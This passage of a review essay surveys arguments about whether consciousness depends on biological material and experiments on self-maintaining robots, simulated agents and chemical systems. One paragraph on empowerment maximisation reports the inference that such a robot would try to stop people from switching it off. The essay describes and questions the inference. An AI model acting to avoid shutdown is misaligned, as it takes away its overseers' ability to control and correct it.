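One of her examples is nitric oxide. Most neurotransmitters cross a narrow gap from one neuron to the next, where they bind to receptors. Nitric oxide is a small molecule that passes straight through cell membranes, so it can affect nearby cells that have no direct connection to the one that released it. Seth uses the same example in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* to show how hard it would be to replace neurons with silicon parts, which would have to detect nitric oxide, or a simulated version of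 it, in an enormous number of places.

Cao's notes also mention astrocytes, star-shaped brain cells that do not fire spikes. Biologists long thought they mainly supported neurons, but they also help regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, such as the startle response. Astrocytes also release the energy carrier ATP as a signal to other cells. Breaking down ATP produces adenosine, which slows many neurons and makes people sleepy. The same molecules are therefore part of both the brain's energy supply and its signalling.

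Even spikes may do more than carry signals between neurons. Seth describes research by Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels, who proposed in 2023 that some apparently spontaneous spikes protect neurons from a build-up of damaging forms of oxygen. An artificial neuron that copied these spikes would reproduce their effect on other neurons but would not need the protection.

It is harder to say how much of this an artificial system would have to copy. In 1998 Phil Husbands and colleagues at Sussex created GasNets, simulated neural networks in which some units released an imaginary gas modelled on nitric oxide. The gas spread outwards and changed how strongly nearby units responded. The researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to produce networks that steered a robot towards a triangle rather than a rectangle under changing light. This generally took fewer attempts than with networks that had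 no gas. So the gas had a useful function, and a computer could perform a simple version of it. Cao's argument is more persuasive about the whole brain, where many such signals all affect one another.

She makes a similar distinction. She doubts that the full collection of states that make up a mind in ordinary life could be reproduced. But she is agnostic or even optimistic about reproducing very specific abilities under restricted conditions, and cites artificial networks that perform some visual tasks and are useful models of the visual system. Her evidence therefore gives much more reason to doubt that silicon could duplicate a human mind than that it could recognise a face.

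### Can the brain's software be separated from its hardware?

In a December 2025 paper, Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru argued that brains do not have separate software and hardware, a view they call biological computationalism. Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism* summarises them as saying that brains process information on many inseparable scales, an arrangement that evolved because it saves energy. Brains also combine discrete events, such as spikes, with continuously varying quantities, such as chemical concentrations in fluid. Milinkovic and Aru think consciousness depends on this kind of computation.

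According to Seth, scales are separable when the higher-level description is "informationally closed", meaning that knowing the lower-level details would not help predict what happens next at the higher level. Engineers design computers to have this property. If a memory cell counts as 1 whenever its voltage is between 0.8 and 1.2 volts, knowing that the voltage is exactly 0.97 does not help predict what the program will do.

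An imaginary neuron shows how this can fail. It receives a signal at every step and fires if it has at least 2 units of energy. Firing uses 2 units, and the neuron regains 1 unit at the end of each step. If it starts with 3 units, it fires at steps 1, 2, 4 and 6. Someone who knows only that the neuron has just fired cannot tell whether it will fire at the next step, because it does so after step 1 but not after step 2. So a description in terms of signals and spikes is not closed.

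But adding a single number, the neuron's energy, makes the prediction exact without tracking any molecules. Even if spikes alone are not enough to describe a brain, spikes plus some chemistry might be. Seth suggests that measures of closure could help researchers find out how far they can abstract from the details of real brains. Until they do, "inseparable" seems too strong, because the evidence shows only that the separation is much less clean than in a computer.

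The continuous quantities are not a decisive obstacle either. A digital computer can only approximate them, but random molecular motion also limits how precisely a cell can use them. Analogue electronics has continuous voltages and currents.

Milinkovic and Aru's conclusion does not rule out artificial systems. According to Research in Estonia (2026), biological computationalism replaces the search for the right program with a search for "the right kind of computing matter". That matter could be something other than living cells, if its computation were similarly inseparable from its physical activity.

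### Seth on consciousness and metabolism

Seth defends what he calls biological naturalism, the view that only living systems can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He leaves open whether a system not based on carbon could be alive in the relevant way.

Seth draws on active inference and the free energy principle, and so treats perception as prediction. Some of the brain's predictions are about the inside of the body, and their main purpose is to control it. For example, a prediction that blood pressure is at a certain level can act as a target that the body works to reach. Seth thinks emotions and moods are how this control feels, which would explain why they are good or bad in a way that the sight of a chair usually isn't. The work of staying alive continues down to individual cells, each of which must keep regenerating itself. He sees no clear line between this process and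 the material that carries it out.

Seth says that these arguments apply to consciousness, not to brain functions in general. He defines intelligence by what a system can do, so a good enough simulation may really be intelligent. But he thinks that if what brains do is inseparable from what they are, other materials might be unable to produce some forms of intelligence. One possible example is an ability that depends on the brain responding at once to changes in thousands of body chemicals.

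His evidence shows that metabolism and cognition are closely connected in animals, but not that they have to be connected in everything that thinks. Schilling and Krauss similarly argue that a physical difference between artificial and biological processes does not by itself show that consciousness requires biology. But as with self-production, there is more reason to require metabolism in a theory of feeling than in a theory of navigation. If an emotion is partly the regulation of a living body, something without a living body may well lack emotions.

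### A silicon circuit that depended on its material

The functions of non-living devices can also depend on fine physical detail, as the robot controllers that Garvie and colleagues evolved show. In an earlier example, from 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a silicon chip that users can rewire electronically. The circuit had to give a steady high output for one of two tones, 1,000 and 10,000 cycles per second, and a steady low output for the other. Thompson allowed it only 100 of the chip's 4,096 logic cells and no clock, which an engineer would normally use to measure time. The algorithm tested all 50 designs in each generation on the real chip.

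After a few thousand generations, the circuit did the task almost perfectly. Fewer than 40 of the cells mattered. A few of these had no wired connection that could affect the output, yet the circuit worked less well if Thompson held them at a fixed value. They presumably influenced the others through the power supply or some other electrical side effect. When he loaded the same design into a different part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%, and it did not work reliably on other chips of the same type. Seth adds that some of Thompson's designs depended on room temperature, and that Thompson tried to overcome this by evolving circuits in fridges set to different temperatures.

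This supports Chirimuuta's idea that a process which makes full use of its material will be hard to move to another material. Geoffrey Hinton has proposed deliberately building computers this way to save energy. He calls the approach "mortal computation" because what the machine has learned is lost when its particular hardware fails. So a machine that is not alive can depend on its material as strongly as an organism does.

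The circuit also shows a weakness in Chirimuuta's argument, because Thompson's design was hard to move to another chip but a different design could easily do the same job. A conventional circuit could tell the two tones apart by counting the ticks of a clock, running at a million ticks per second, during each cycle of the tone. It would count about 1,000 for the lower tone and 100 for the higher one, and it would work on any suitable chip. Similarly, it may be practically impossible to copy a brain's way of remembering into silicon, but still possible to build a good memory that uses silicon's own properties.

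Chirimuuta could reply that a brain has a vast number of abilities that share the same cells, so an engineer who replaced each ability with a simple substitute might lose the way they work together. That is a reasonable reply for human minds as a whole, and her conclusion is mostly about them. She argues that human-like general intelligence, including consciousness and understanding, is not feasible on digital hardware. But she allows that artificial networks might have, or already have, an "alien" form of information processing that people may want to call cognition.

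### Cost and impossibility

Chirimuuta reports Zoe Drayson's objection that arguments from neurochemistry rest on a misunderstanding of medium independence. The physical properties of neurons affect how they process information, as the properties of transistors do in a computer. But according to Drayson, a computation is the implementation of a formal system, so if brains compute, their computations are just as medium independent as a laptop's. Her objection seems correct if one accepts her definition of computation. It doesn't settle whether brains implement formal systems at all, which Chirimuuta doubts, or whether the same computation could feasibly be run in another material.

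A more direct reply is that much simpler models may be good enough. Chirimuuta acknowledges that neuroscientists have not settled how much detail they can leave out, and mentions a surprising result from 2018. Anton Arkhipov and colleagues built a detailed model of 45,000 neurons in the part of a mouse's brain that processes vision, and compared its responses with those of real mice. A drastically simplified version still did fairly well on many measurements, although its numbers matched the experiments less closely. The model covered only one layer of one brain area, and it reproduced responses to images, not learning or the guiding of an animal. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every detail of a neuron is essential to what it contributes.

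Judgements about how much energy computers need can also become outdated. Since 2000, computers have roughly doubled the work they do per unit of energy every two and a half years. At that rate, they would close a 118,000-fold gap, which is about 17 doublings, in a little over forty years, though the rate may well fall as engineers approach physical limits. Chirimuuta recognises that breakthroughs could change what is feasible, but she thinks speculating about them distracts from what biology can teach us now. She also says nobody has yet estimated whether a simulation with enough of the brain's chemistry would merely exceed present energy supplies or would need resources on a cosmic scale. Without such an estimate, her argument shows that copying a brain would be very inefficient, but not that it is infeasible.

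*Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025), a blog post on Milinkovic and Aru's paper, asks why their claim would be true of consciousness when it isn't true of so many other things the body does, like motor control. The post attributes this question to the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau. Muscles are also made of living cells that burn sugar and repair themselves, yet machines with electric motors can walk.

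For a long time, walking robots were very inefficient. In 2005 Steven Collins and colleagues estimated that Honda's humanoid robot Asimo used about sixteen times as much energy as a person to move the same weight the same distance. They also described a robot, built at Cornell University, that walked about as efficiently as a person. It had small motors but let its legs swing naturally instead of controlling every movement. Much of Asimo's extra energy use therefore came from its design rather than its lack of living muscle. But the Cornell robot could only walk forwards on level ground, whereas Asimo could also turn and climb stairs. An animal can do all of this and also heal its own injuries.

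## How far have simulated agents and robots come in maintaining themselves?

Researchers have been trying since the 1940s to build machines that maintain themselves, as an animal does when it heals an injury. Most have worked on one part of the problem at a time, such as recovering from a disturbance, sustaining a habit, finding food or replacing a component.

### Ashby's homeostat

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby completed the homeostat in 1948, using military surplus parts. *The Thinking Machine* (Haug, 2016) describes its four identical units. Each had a magnet with a vane that dipped into a trough of water. A unit gave no output when its vane was in the middle of the trough, but when the vane was off-centre, the unit sent a current to the others and back to itself. These currents moved the magnets, so each vane's position affected how all the others moved.

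Whether the vanes come to rest in the middle depends on the strengths and directions of the connections. Two units are enough to show this. Suppose their vanes are at distances x and y from the middle, and

dx/dt = −x + 2y

dy/dt = −2x − y

Any disturbance dies out, because y pushes x in one direction while x pushes y in the other. Reversing the connection from x to y changes the second equation to dy/dt = 2x − y. The vanes then drive each other outwards, and almost any disturbance grows. Reversing the other connection too makes the system stable again.

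Ashby built the homeostat to find a workable set of connections without his help. Each unit had a stepping switch that set some of its connections to values from a table of random numbers. According to a Strix Research summary of the design, each switch had 25 positions, so four switches had 390,625 combinations. A switch moved only when a magnet strayed beyond a critical distance, and it moved again if the new values did not bring the magnet back. Once all the magnets stayed within their limits, the machine kept that combination. Ashby called such a system ultrastable.

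In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) reports several tests of the machine. In one, he reversed a connection among three units, and the machine regained stability by reversing another, as in the example above. In another, he tied two magnets together with a light glass fibre, a complication he hadn't thought of until the machine was finished. The machine became unstable, then found new settings that worked. These settings relied on the fibre, so the machine became unstable again when he removed it.

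Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot connected to the ailerons the wrong way round. An ordinary autopilot would make every roll worse until the plane crashed, whereas an ultrastable one would do so only until the roll was large enough to trigger new connections, though it might have to try several sets before one worked.

Blind search also slows as a system grows. Battle reports in *Ashby's mobile homeostat* that systems with more units took longer. If each unit independently had an even chance of being stable at a random setting, four units would need 16 attempts on average and forty would need about a trillion.

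The homeostat is a physical machine that responds to a limit. But Ashby chose that limit, and the machine's magnets and switches last just as well when it is unstable and a vane stays at the end of its trough.

### Homeostatic adaptation

Ashby also suggested that a mobile homeostat could seek bright light. *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* (Battle, 2015) describes simulations in which the original design kept a robot near a lamp, and a physical robot built on the same plan. Ezequiel Di Paolo had used a different kind of controller for a similar task in 2000. People who wear goggles that swap left and right stumble at first, but many eventually move about normally. Di Paolo asked the harder question of whether a robot could adapt to such a swap without any preparation for it.

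His simulated robot had a round body, two wheels and two light sensors, and it had to approach a series of lamps that appeared one at a time. Its controller was a small neural network. As long as a neuron's activity stayed within a set range, the connections leading to it did not change. Outside that range they changed according to one of several rules, the simplest of which was roughly:

Δw = η p zᵢ zⱼ

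Here w is the strength of the connection from neuron i to neuron j, the two z terms are the neurons' firing rates, and η controls the speed and direction of the change. The factor p is zero while neuron j is within its range and grows in magnitude the further the neuron moves outside that range. These changes are less random than the homeostat's because they depend on the neurons' activity, but the rule has no term for light.

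An evolutionary algorithm set the details of the network, favouring robots that got close to the lamps, stayed near them, and kept their neurons' activity within range. Di Paolo then swapped the left and right sensors, which had never happened while the robots were evolving.

A simpler robot shows why this is a serious problem. Suppose each sensor drives the wheel on the opposite side, and a lamp to the robot's left produces a reading of 0.8 in the left sensor and 0.6 in the right. The right wheel turns faster, so the robot turns left, towards the lamp. If the sensors are swapped, the left wheel turns faster and the robot turns away.

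Di Paolo's robots also moved away from the lamps at first, but some, though not all, later approached them again. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, explain that evolution had linked the two things it rewarded in these robots. When the robots stopped approaching lamps, their neurons' activity left the permitted range and the connections began to change. The connections kept changing until the activity was stable again, and because of the link, the robots then approached lamps as before.

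Di Paolo later criticised his own experiment because only selection had linked approaching light to keeping neurons within their firing range. Nothing about a neuron's firing range requires light, and he could equally have selected robots whose neurons stayed within range only while the robots fled from lamps. A mouse that stops finding food runs out of the energy its neurons need, but a simulated robot that never finds another lamp can go on computing indefinitely. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a system can repair its behaviour without any information about what went wrong, but much weaker evidence that the behaviour matters to the system.

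### Why more evolution may not help

Di Paolo and Iizuka doubt that a longer evolutionary run would produce an agent with goals of its own. They describe an experiment in which Tuci and colleagues tried to evolve robots that could learn whether their goal was near a lamp or far from it. The goal was near the lamp in half the cases. A robot could have gone to the lamp to find out which case it was in, then used that knowledge on later attempts. Instead, the early robots ignored the lamp and always moved in the same direction, which took them to the goal half the time. Learning evolved only after Tuci and colleagues gave robots in the early generations extra rewards for approaching the lamp.

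So more sophisticated behaviour may need more work from the designer. Di Paolo and Iizuka, like Froese and Ziemke, think this work should go into creating the conditions for a system to form itself.

Di Paolo and Iizuka also use a version of Randall Beer's circle-catching agent to show what they think designers should avoid. Their agent caught circles when an external signal was 0 and diamonds when it was 1, and the best versions succeeded more than 85% of the time. They then added a small oscillating circuit that set the signal according to its own phase and what the agent was seeing. The agent now caught some circles and avoided others, so it appeared to change its mind. But the circuit could have done the same job from another room by remote control. They conclude that autonomy depends on how a whole system is organised and can't be added to it as a separate function.

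Their alternative is a model of preference. A simulated robot can approach two kinds of lamp, and each of its neurons has two permitted ranges of activity instead of one. Evolution favours robots whose neurons stay in the first range while the robot approaches one kind of lamp and in the second while it approaches the other. The evolved robots kept to one kind of lamp for a time and later switched, although no module represented the choice.

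This model is better integrated than the agent with the added circuit, and its preference, which lasts but can change, is more like an animal's. But the objection about selection still applies, because the researchers chose both ranges and rewarded the link to the lamps. Di Paolo and Iizuka accept that neither model comes close to being autonomous.

### A simulated metabolism

In 2010 Matthew Egbert, Xabier Barandiaran and Di Paolo published a model in which the link between viability and behaviour was less arbitrary. Biologists usually treat bacterial chemotaxis as independent of metabolism, partly because Julius Adler's mutants swam towards a sugar they could not use. Egbert and his colleagues instead simulated a cell that had no separate receptors and whose metabolic state controlled how often it tumbled.

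The metabolism was a small network of reactions in which a product helped to make more of itself from resources in the environment. A simplified equation for such a product is

dC/dt = 0.1RC − 0.2C

where C is the amount of the product and R is the amount of the resource nearby. The last term is decay. With R at 3, C grows by about 10% per minute, while with R at 1 it shrinks by about 10% per minute, and if C reaches zero no amount of resource will restart it. A cell that tumbled often while C was falling and rarely while it was rising would tend to drift towards places where R was above 2.

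The simulated cells gathered near resources they could use and avoided chemicals that interfered with their metabolism. They needed no sensors for particular chemicals, because anything that affected their metabolic reactions also affected how they swam. In a 2012 paper, the same researchers let the cells encounter compounds that activated new metabolic pathways. The cells' behaviour towards such a compound changed as soon as it affected their metabolism, without requiring generations of selection.

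The reactions that make up the cell's metabolism now also control its movement, so if they stop, the cell loses both. Its movement in turn affects whether the reactions continue. This comes much closer to what enactivists mean by adaptivity than a robot evolved to move towards lamps does.

The modellers still decided that the reactions would influence tumbling, and in which direction, and they gave the cell a boundary instead of having it produce its own. Like other simulated cells, this one was precarious only because the rules of its program made it so.

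### Habits that fade without practice

In 2014, Egbert and Barandiaran modelled a different kind of self-maintenance, in which habits keep themselves going. This is the idea behind sensorimotor autonomy. The model stores many points, each recording a robot's sensor readings and motor speeds at one moment and how they were changing. When the robot's current readings and speeds come close to a stored point, it tends to continue as it did before.

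Each point has a weight, w, that determines its influence:

dw/dt = −1 + 10d

The value of d is 1 when the robot is exactly at the point and falls towards 0 as the robot's state moves away from it. A point the robot never revisits therefore loses one unit of weight per unit of time. To keep its weight, a point needs an average d of at least 0.1, which it would get if the robot spent a tenth of its time exactly there.

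In one experiment, a preset signal first drove a simulated robot back and forth near a lamp. When the stored points took over, the robot continued in a similar pattern. In other runs, the model started with random points, and the robot wandered until it fell into a repeating pattern. The pattern that formed depended on the robot's body and surroundings as well as the stored points, because all of them affected which states the robot returned to.

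Here the habit and the points preserve each other, so the model has closure of a simple kind. It also has precariousness, since either would disappear without the other. It lacks adaptivity, because nothing detects that a habit is weakening and acts to save it. The habit also need not be useful to the robot. If a robot circled a lamp until its battery was flat, that would still be a successful habit in the model's terms.

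Egbert and Lola Cañamero dealt with part of this problem by making the survival of habits depend on whether variables such as the robot's energy stayed within their limits, though they still had to choose the variables and limits. A deeper worry is that the points fade only because of the −1 in the equation. A programmer could make unused habits last indefinitely by deleting that term, but a biologist can't remove an enzyme's tendency to decay.

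### Empowerment as an intrinsic value

All these models contain some preferred quantity that a researcher picked, such as a range of firing rates. Guckelsberger and Salge, in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, propose a more general quantity called empowerment, which does not refer to lamps, energy or any other particular goal:

E = max I(S′; A)

A is the agent's action, S′ is what its sensors read afterwards, and I is the information each gives about the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose among its actions. Empowerment is high when different actions would have different effects that the agent could detect.

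A simple example is an agent on a grid that can move up, down, left or right and senses its position. In the open, its four actions lead to four different positions, so its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corridor that blocks two directions, it can end up in only three positions (two new ones or where it started), so its empowerment is about 1.6 bits. At the end of the corridor its empowerment is 1 bit, and with walls on all four sides it is zero. An agent that maximises empowerment tends to move into the open and keep its options available, whether or not it uses them.

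Guckelsberger and Salge treat zero empowerment as the limit of an agent's viability. A robot that has been switched off has no empowerment, even with a full battery, because it can do nothing to regain control. They infer that a robot that maintained its empowerment would try to stop people from switching it off. They also argue that empowerment lets an agent distinguish better conditions from worse ones before anything goes wrong. On a windy bridge, for example, the edge is riskier than the middle because the wind is more likely to carry the agent somewhere it can no longer act. In a 2014 simulation by Guckelsberger and Daniel Polani, agents of this kind sustained themselves even when energy was scarce.

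This looks useful as a general way of avoiding traps, but it is less convincing as a measure of viability, because having more options does not always make survival more likely. A hibernating hedgehog can do very little, yet staying curled up in its nest may be how it survives the winter. Similarly, a switched-off robot has not fallen apart, as Guckelsberger and Salge recognise, and somebody can usually switch it on again.

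Guckelsberger and Salge go further and say that a system which keeps its empowerment above zero realises organisational closure. That seems too strong. A sturdy robot on mains power in an empty room has positive empowerment whatever it does, although none of its parts depends on its behaviour. They concede that maximising empowerment does not by itself make an agent's existence precarious, and that they have assumed the agent already has a boundary. Their proposal therefore offers a way for an agent to be adaptive if something else makes it vulnerable. The designer also still decides that the agent should maximise empowerment, even though empowerment is calculated from the agent's own actions and sensors.

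### Bodies that can be damaged

Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that engineers should build vulnerable robots that have to keep their bodies within a fairly narrow range of conditions. They recommended soft materials full of sensors, so that a robot could detect cuts and changes in pressure across its body and learn to connect them with what it saw and heard. They hoped that such machines would act as if they had feelings and behave more flexibly as a result.

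The question of whose goals a machine pursues motivated this work. Sims (2022), in *Self-Concern Across Scales*, illustrates it with a system that recognises threatening dogs 99% of the time but does nothing to avoid being bitten. Sims thinks that machines need something like an organism's tendency to bring about the states that allow it to maintain itself. Among other things, he thinks the system's parts must share a fate to some degree. A mouse's eyes fail soon after its heart stops, whereas a robot's camera can keep working after its wheels break.

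Man and Damasio's paper proposed an idea and did not report a finished robot. In 2022 they and Hartmut Neven tested part of the idea in software, with a neural network that classified pictures of digits and clothes. Some kinds of picture increased the excitability of the network's units and others reduced it, which changed how fast the network learned. Classifying pictures correctly therefore helped it regulate itself. When the researchers kept changing which label went with which picture, the self-regulating networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the changes were fastest.

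This shows that vulnerability can be useful to a learner. But the researchers decided what effect each picture would have, and a soft body doesn't automatically remove the need for such decisions. Silicone tears more easily than steel, but a torn silicone arm doesn't heal, and a robot won't avoid tearing it unless someone has connected the damage to the robot's behaviour.

Yin and Wu (2026), in *Generative models of living development*, suggest criteria for when such a connection amounts to what they call functional concern. On their account, a variable must help maintain the system's working organisation, affect what the system does in several areas of activity, make the system vulnerable when the variable is disturbed, and be open to change through the system's own history. Calling the variable "energy" or "pain" is not enough. They leave open whether a system that met these criteria would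 experience anything.

The imaginary foraging robot, which lost its program if its battery ran down, meets only some of these criteria. Its charge keeps it working, and draining the battery endangers it. But the charge affects only its steering, and the robot cannot learn to respond differently to a low charge. A version that also slowed down and explored less when short of energy, and learned from past shortages how early to turn back, would meet more of the criteria. It would still have the same factory-made parts, so Yin and Wu's criteria are easier to meet than a requirement that the robot produce itself.

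### Robots that eat

Engineers have also built machines that collect their own energy from organic matter, which is closer to food than sunlight is. A microbial fuel cell contains bacteria that break down this matter and pass electrons to an electrode. The electrons flow through a circuit to a second electrode, where they combine with oxygen, and the current can power a machine.

Ioannis Ieropoulos, Chris Melhuish, John Greenman and colleagues in Bristol used such cells in a series of robots called EcoBots. EcoBot-II, from the mid-2000s, ran on dead flies. It crept towards a light, with long pauses to build up enough charge for each movement. EcoBot-III, which they described in 2010, could also take in food and water and get rid of its waste, and it kept itself running for about a week.

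Unlike the simulated agents, the EcoBots are physical and handle real energy. EcoBot-III also has a kind of closure, because its pumps need electricity from the bacteria and the bacteria need the food that the pumps deliver. If the pumps stopped for long enough, the bacteria would starve, but the frame, motors and electronics would stay intact. Only the living part of the robot is truly precarious, so EcoBot-III is better evidence about combining machines with organisms than about non-biological self-maintenance.

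### Robots that grow by absorbing others

Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University worked on how robots maintain their bodies rather than their energy supply. In a 2025 paper, they defined "robot metabolism" as a robot's ability to grow and repair itself using material from its surroundings or from other robots. Under their definition, outside machinery cannot help with assembly, and people can supply only energy and material, including complete robot parts.

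Truss Links are robot modules made of motorised bars that can lengthen and shorten, with magnetic connectors at the ends. A single link can crawl, and several can join to make flat shapes, such as a triangle or a three-pointed star, which can then fold into three-dimensional ones. A tetrahedron made of links picked up an extra link and used it like a walking stick, which increased its speed downhill by about two thirds. Robots made of links could also recover after coming apart and replace a link that had stopped working.

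This is physical growth, and the tetrahedron's new part improved what it could do. However, the links were not adaptive in Di Paolo's sense, because they followed commands from a computer and did not detect and respond to threats to themselves. They also came ready-made, with motors, batteries and electronics inside.

A Truss Link robot cannot make its own components, but that alone is not a fair objection, because organisms also rely on others for some complicated parts. Humans cannot make nine of the amino acids in their proteins or most of the vitamins they need. However, a human body breaks food down and builds it into thousands of different molecules, including the enzymes that do the building. The robot uses each link as it is, and no number of links can make another one. The factory that makes the links therefore carries out most of what metabolism does in a cell.

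The table compares the systems. "Supplied" refers to conditions that a self-maintaining organism would provide or have by nature.

| System | Physical or simulated | Conditions it meets | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostat | Physical | A crude form of adaptivity, by trial and error | The limits on the magnets |
| Di Paolo's light-seeking robots | Simulated | Some adaptivity | The range of activity and, through selection, its link to light |
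| Metabolism-based chemotaxis | Simulated | Closure and precariousness, with some adaptivity | The boundary, and how the reactions affect swimming |
| Self-sustaining habits | Simulated | Closure and precariousness of habits | The rule that makes unused habits fade |
| Empowerment maximisation | Mostly simulated | Adaptivity, if the agent looks far enough ahead | The boundary, the source of any precariousness, and the value itself |
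| Man and colleagues' network | Simulated | Some adaptivity | Which pictures help or harm it |
| EcoBot-III | Physical, with living bacteria | Closure and precariousness in its energy supply | A durable body and the feeding mechanism |
| Truss Links | Physical | Growth and replacement of parts, but none of the three in full | Finished modules and the commands that move them |

Apart from the robot that depends on living bacteria, the systems with closure and precariousness are all simulated. An engineer could bring physical robots closer to them by making a Truss Link robot find its own charge and spare links, and lose its learned ways of moving unless it used them. Such a robot would act to keep its charge, its links and what it had learned. But if it ran out of spare links, its parts would wear out one at a time, whatever it did.

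## What have chemical systems and engineered living tissue shown?

A pattern that depends on a chemical reaction is precarious from the start, because fuel runs out and waste builds up whether or not anyone planned for it. Chemists cannot remove this decay as a programmer can remove it from a simulation. Some researchers have therefore looked for the beginnings of cognition in matter that organises itself. Others have put living cells to new uses.

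### Oil droplets that swim

The best-known example is a droplet of nitrobenzene, a heavy oil, in strongly alkaline water. The oil contains oleic anhydride. At the droplet's surface, water splits each oleic anhydride molecule into two molecules of oleic acid, a soap-like substance that lowers the surface tension. If one side makes slightly more oleic acid, the higher tension elsewhere pulls the surface away from that side. This Marangoni flow circulates the oil and propels the droplet towards the side where the reaction is faster. The droplet leaves a trail of less alkaline water, where the reaction would be slower, so it tends to move away from its own waste. For the same reason, it moves towards more alkaline water.

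Hanczyc and Ikegami (2010), in *Chemical Basis for Minimal Cognition*, argue that such a droplet couples sensing to movement, because its surroundings affect its chemistry, which in turn affects where it goes. They say that cognitive processes "may emerge" from this kind of state.

Hanczyc's *Droplets* (2014) reports that the droplets move for minutes to hours, until the fuel is gone or too much waste has built up. Taro Toyota and colleagues made droplets that take their fuel from the water instead. In Chemistry World's *Researchers have developed a new kind of self-propelling oil droplet*, team member Tadashi Sugawara says that these keep moving as long as someone adds fuel.

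Some droplets have got through mazes by following a gradient of acid or salt that already leads to the exit. Hanczyc compares droplets of this type, which have no reaction of their own, to a ball rolling downhill. A slime mould, by contrast, first explores many paths through a maze and then reinforces the one that works.

Hanczyc also reports signs of memory in the timing of a droplet's stops and starts, but he thinks the memory may lie in the water around the droplet. In the same way, a person can search a snowy field without remembering where they have been, by avoiding their own footprints. The droplet's past affects what it does next, but this need not mean that anything inside it has learned.

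Egbert (2021), in *Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets*, uses a computer model to ask whether droplets preserve themselves. A drop of oil in water is stable without self-preservation, but the combination of reaction, surface flow and movement is precarious because it stops when its supplies run out. In the model, the reaction needs a fuel and alkalinity from the water.

Swimming was supposed to keep the droplet's chemical process going, but a droplet with a fixed supply of fuel ran out sooner when it swam towards more alkaline water than when Egbert held it still. It made the same total amount of product in both cases.

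When the water also contained fuel, with the most fuel in one place and the highest alkalinity in another, the droplet swung back and forth, each time towards whichever it was shorter of, and settled between the two places. When Egbert made the fuel harder to absorb, the droplet settled closer to the fuel. It did this without a specific rule in the model, because the droplet always moves towards the side where its reaction is running fastest, and that depends on what the reaction lacks.

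This is close to adaptivity, but the droplet responds to the speed of its reaction, not to how long the reaction will last. A faster reaction tends to last longer only if the droplet can refuel, which the laboratory droplets that Egbert modelled cannot do. Even in the model, a droplet that used up the supplies around it eventually got stuck because it could not detect the untouched supplies further away.

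### Beads that keep a current flowing

Dilip Kondepudi, Bruce Kay and James Dixon found similar behaviour in a system with no chemical reaction. Metal beads lie in a dish of shallow oil that also contains a grounding electrode. *Functional Interdependence in Coupled Dissipative Structures* describes a second electrode, 5 cm above the dish, that sprays charge onto the oil at high voltage. The charged beads attract one another and the grounding electrode, and link up into branching chains, or "trees", that carry the charge away.

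The researchers measure the rate at which a tree produces entropy, which is roughly the rate at which it turns useful energy into waste heat, divided by the temperature:

Σ = VI/T

V is the voltage, I is the current and T is the temperature. With invented values of 20,000 volts, one millionth of an amp and 300 kelvin, Σ is about 67 millionths of a watt per kelvin. The power supply holds V constant and T hardly changes, so Σ rises and falls with the current.

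In *End-Directed Evolution and the Emergence of Energy-Seeking Behavior in a Complex System*, Kondepudi, Kay and Dixon (2015) report that the trees move like worms and tend towards arrangements that carry more current. A tree drains the charge from the oil near its tips, then swings to where charge is still plentiful. The researchers call this behaviour energy-seeking. In *Oscillatory dynamics of an electrically driven dissipative structure*, De Bari, Dixon and colleagues (2019) reproduced the swinging with a model of the electrical forces.

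In *Dissipative Structures, Organisms and Evolution* (2020), Kondepudi, De Bari and Dixon call the trees dissipative structures, patterns that exist only because energy flows through them, and argue that organisms are complex versions of the same thing. Such structures re-form after damage. Once a tree exists, the beads at its tips collect charge and those in the middle pass it on. No engineer assigned these roles, whereas a machine part gets its function from the machine's designer or user.

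This is a real difference from a robot, but "energy-seeking" suggests more than the experiments show. Electrical attraction is enough to explain why a tree swings towards charge, and the experimenters supply the voltage whatever the tree does. If they switch it off, the beads remain intact, but the tree can't re-form after being knocked apart. There is also no general law that such systems maximise entropy production. The 2020 paper gives an ordinary resistor as a counterexample. When it is switched on, it heats up, which raises its resistance and lowers its entropy production.

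### Are plasmas autonomous?

A plasma is a gas in which many atoms have lost electrons, as in a neon sign. Fine dust grains in a plasma become charged and can arrange themselves into crystals, strings and perhaps helices. In *Life as Plasmas*, Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) propose that such dusty plasmas meet the physical conditions for a minimal kind of autonomy, though they do not claim that plasmas are alive.

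Dust grains with the same charge should repel one another, but ions streaming past them can create a weak attraction. Hinrichs and colleagues' main argument is that a helix of grains channels this stream, and the channelled stream keeps the grains in a helix. The structure and the flow would then sustain each other. Without power, the structure would fall apart at once, and nobody could pause it and restart it later as they could a simulation.

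The evidence comes from earlier studies of plasmas, including experiments on the International Space Station in which dust formed long filaments. Some studies show that a dust crystal melts and freezes at different gas pressures, so its present state depends partly on its past. Hinrichs and colleagues made no new measurements of plasmas, but tested three of their proposed measures on computer models of a heated fluid and a chemical pattern that maintains itself. Two measures gave the opposite of the predicted result, and the third barely distinguished the systems. They expected one measure to be above zero in anything that maintains its own organisation, but it was −0.69 for the self-maintaining pattern and +0.69 for the fluid.

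Hinrichs and colleagues blame the single quantity they tracked, the unevenness of each pattern, and say they have not measured closure. That is a fair account of the test, but it is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that plasmas demonstrably satisfy all the conditions. Laboratory plasmas also get their power from outside, and their structures pass no information on to later ones. The proposal's best point is about precariousness, which seems to need no biology. But a dust structure that changes shape when the power changes is not necessarily protecting itself.

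### Droplets that make their own skin

The beads and dust grains don't make any of their own parts. In the late 1980s Pier Luigi Luisi and Francisco Varela proposed a chemical system that would, and Luisi's group soon built it. *Wetware network-based AI* (Damiano, Fleres and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

The system consists of water droplets about 5 nanometres across in an oily solvent. Each droplet contains lithium hydroxide and has a skin made of an alcohol and a soap called octanoate. The experimenters add an oily compound, octyl octanoate, which sticks to the skin. The lithium hydroxide splits this compound into more octanoate and alcohol, both of which can join the skin.

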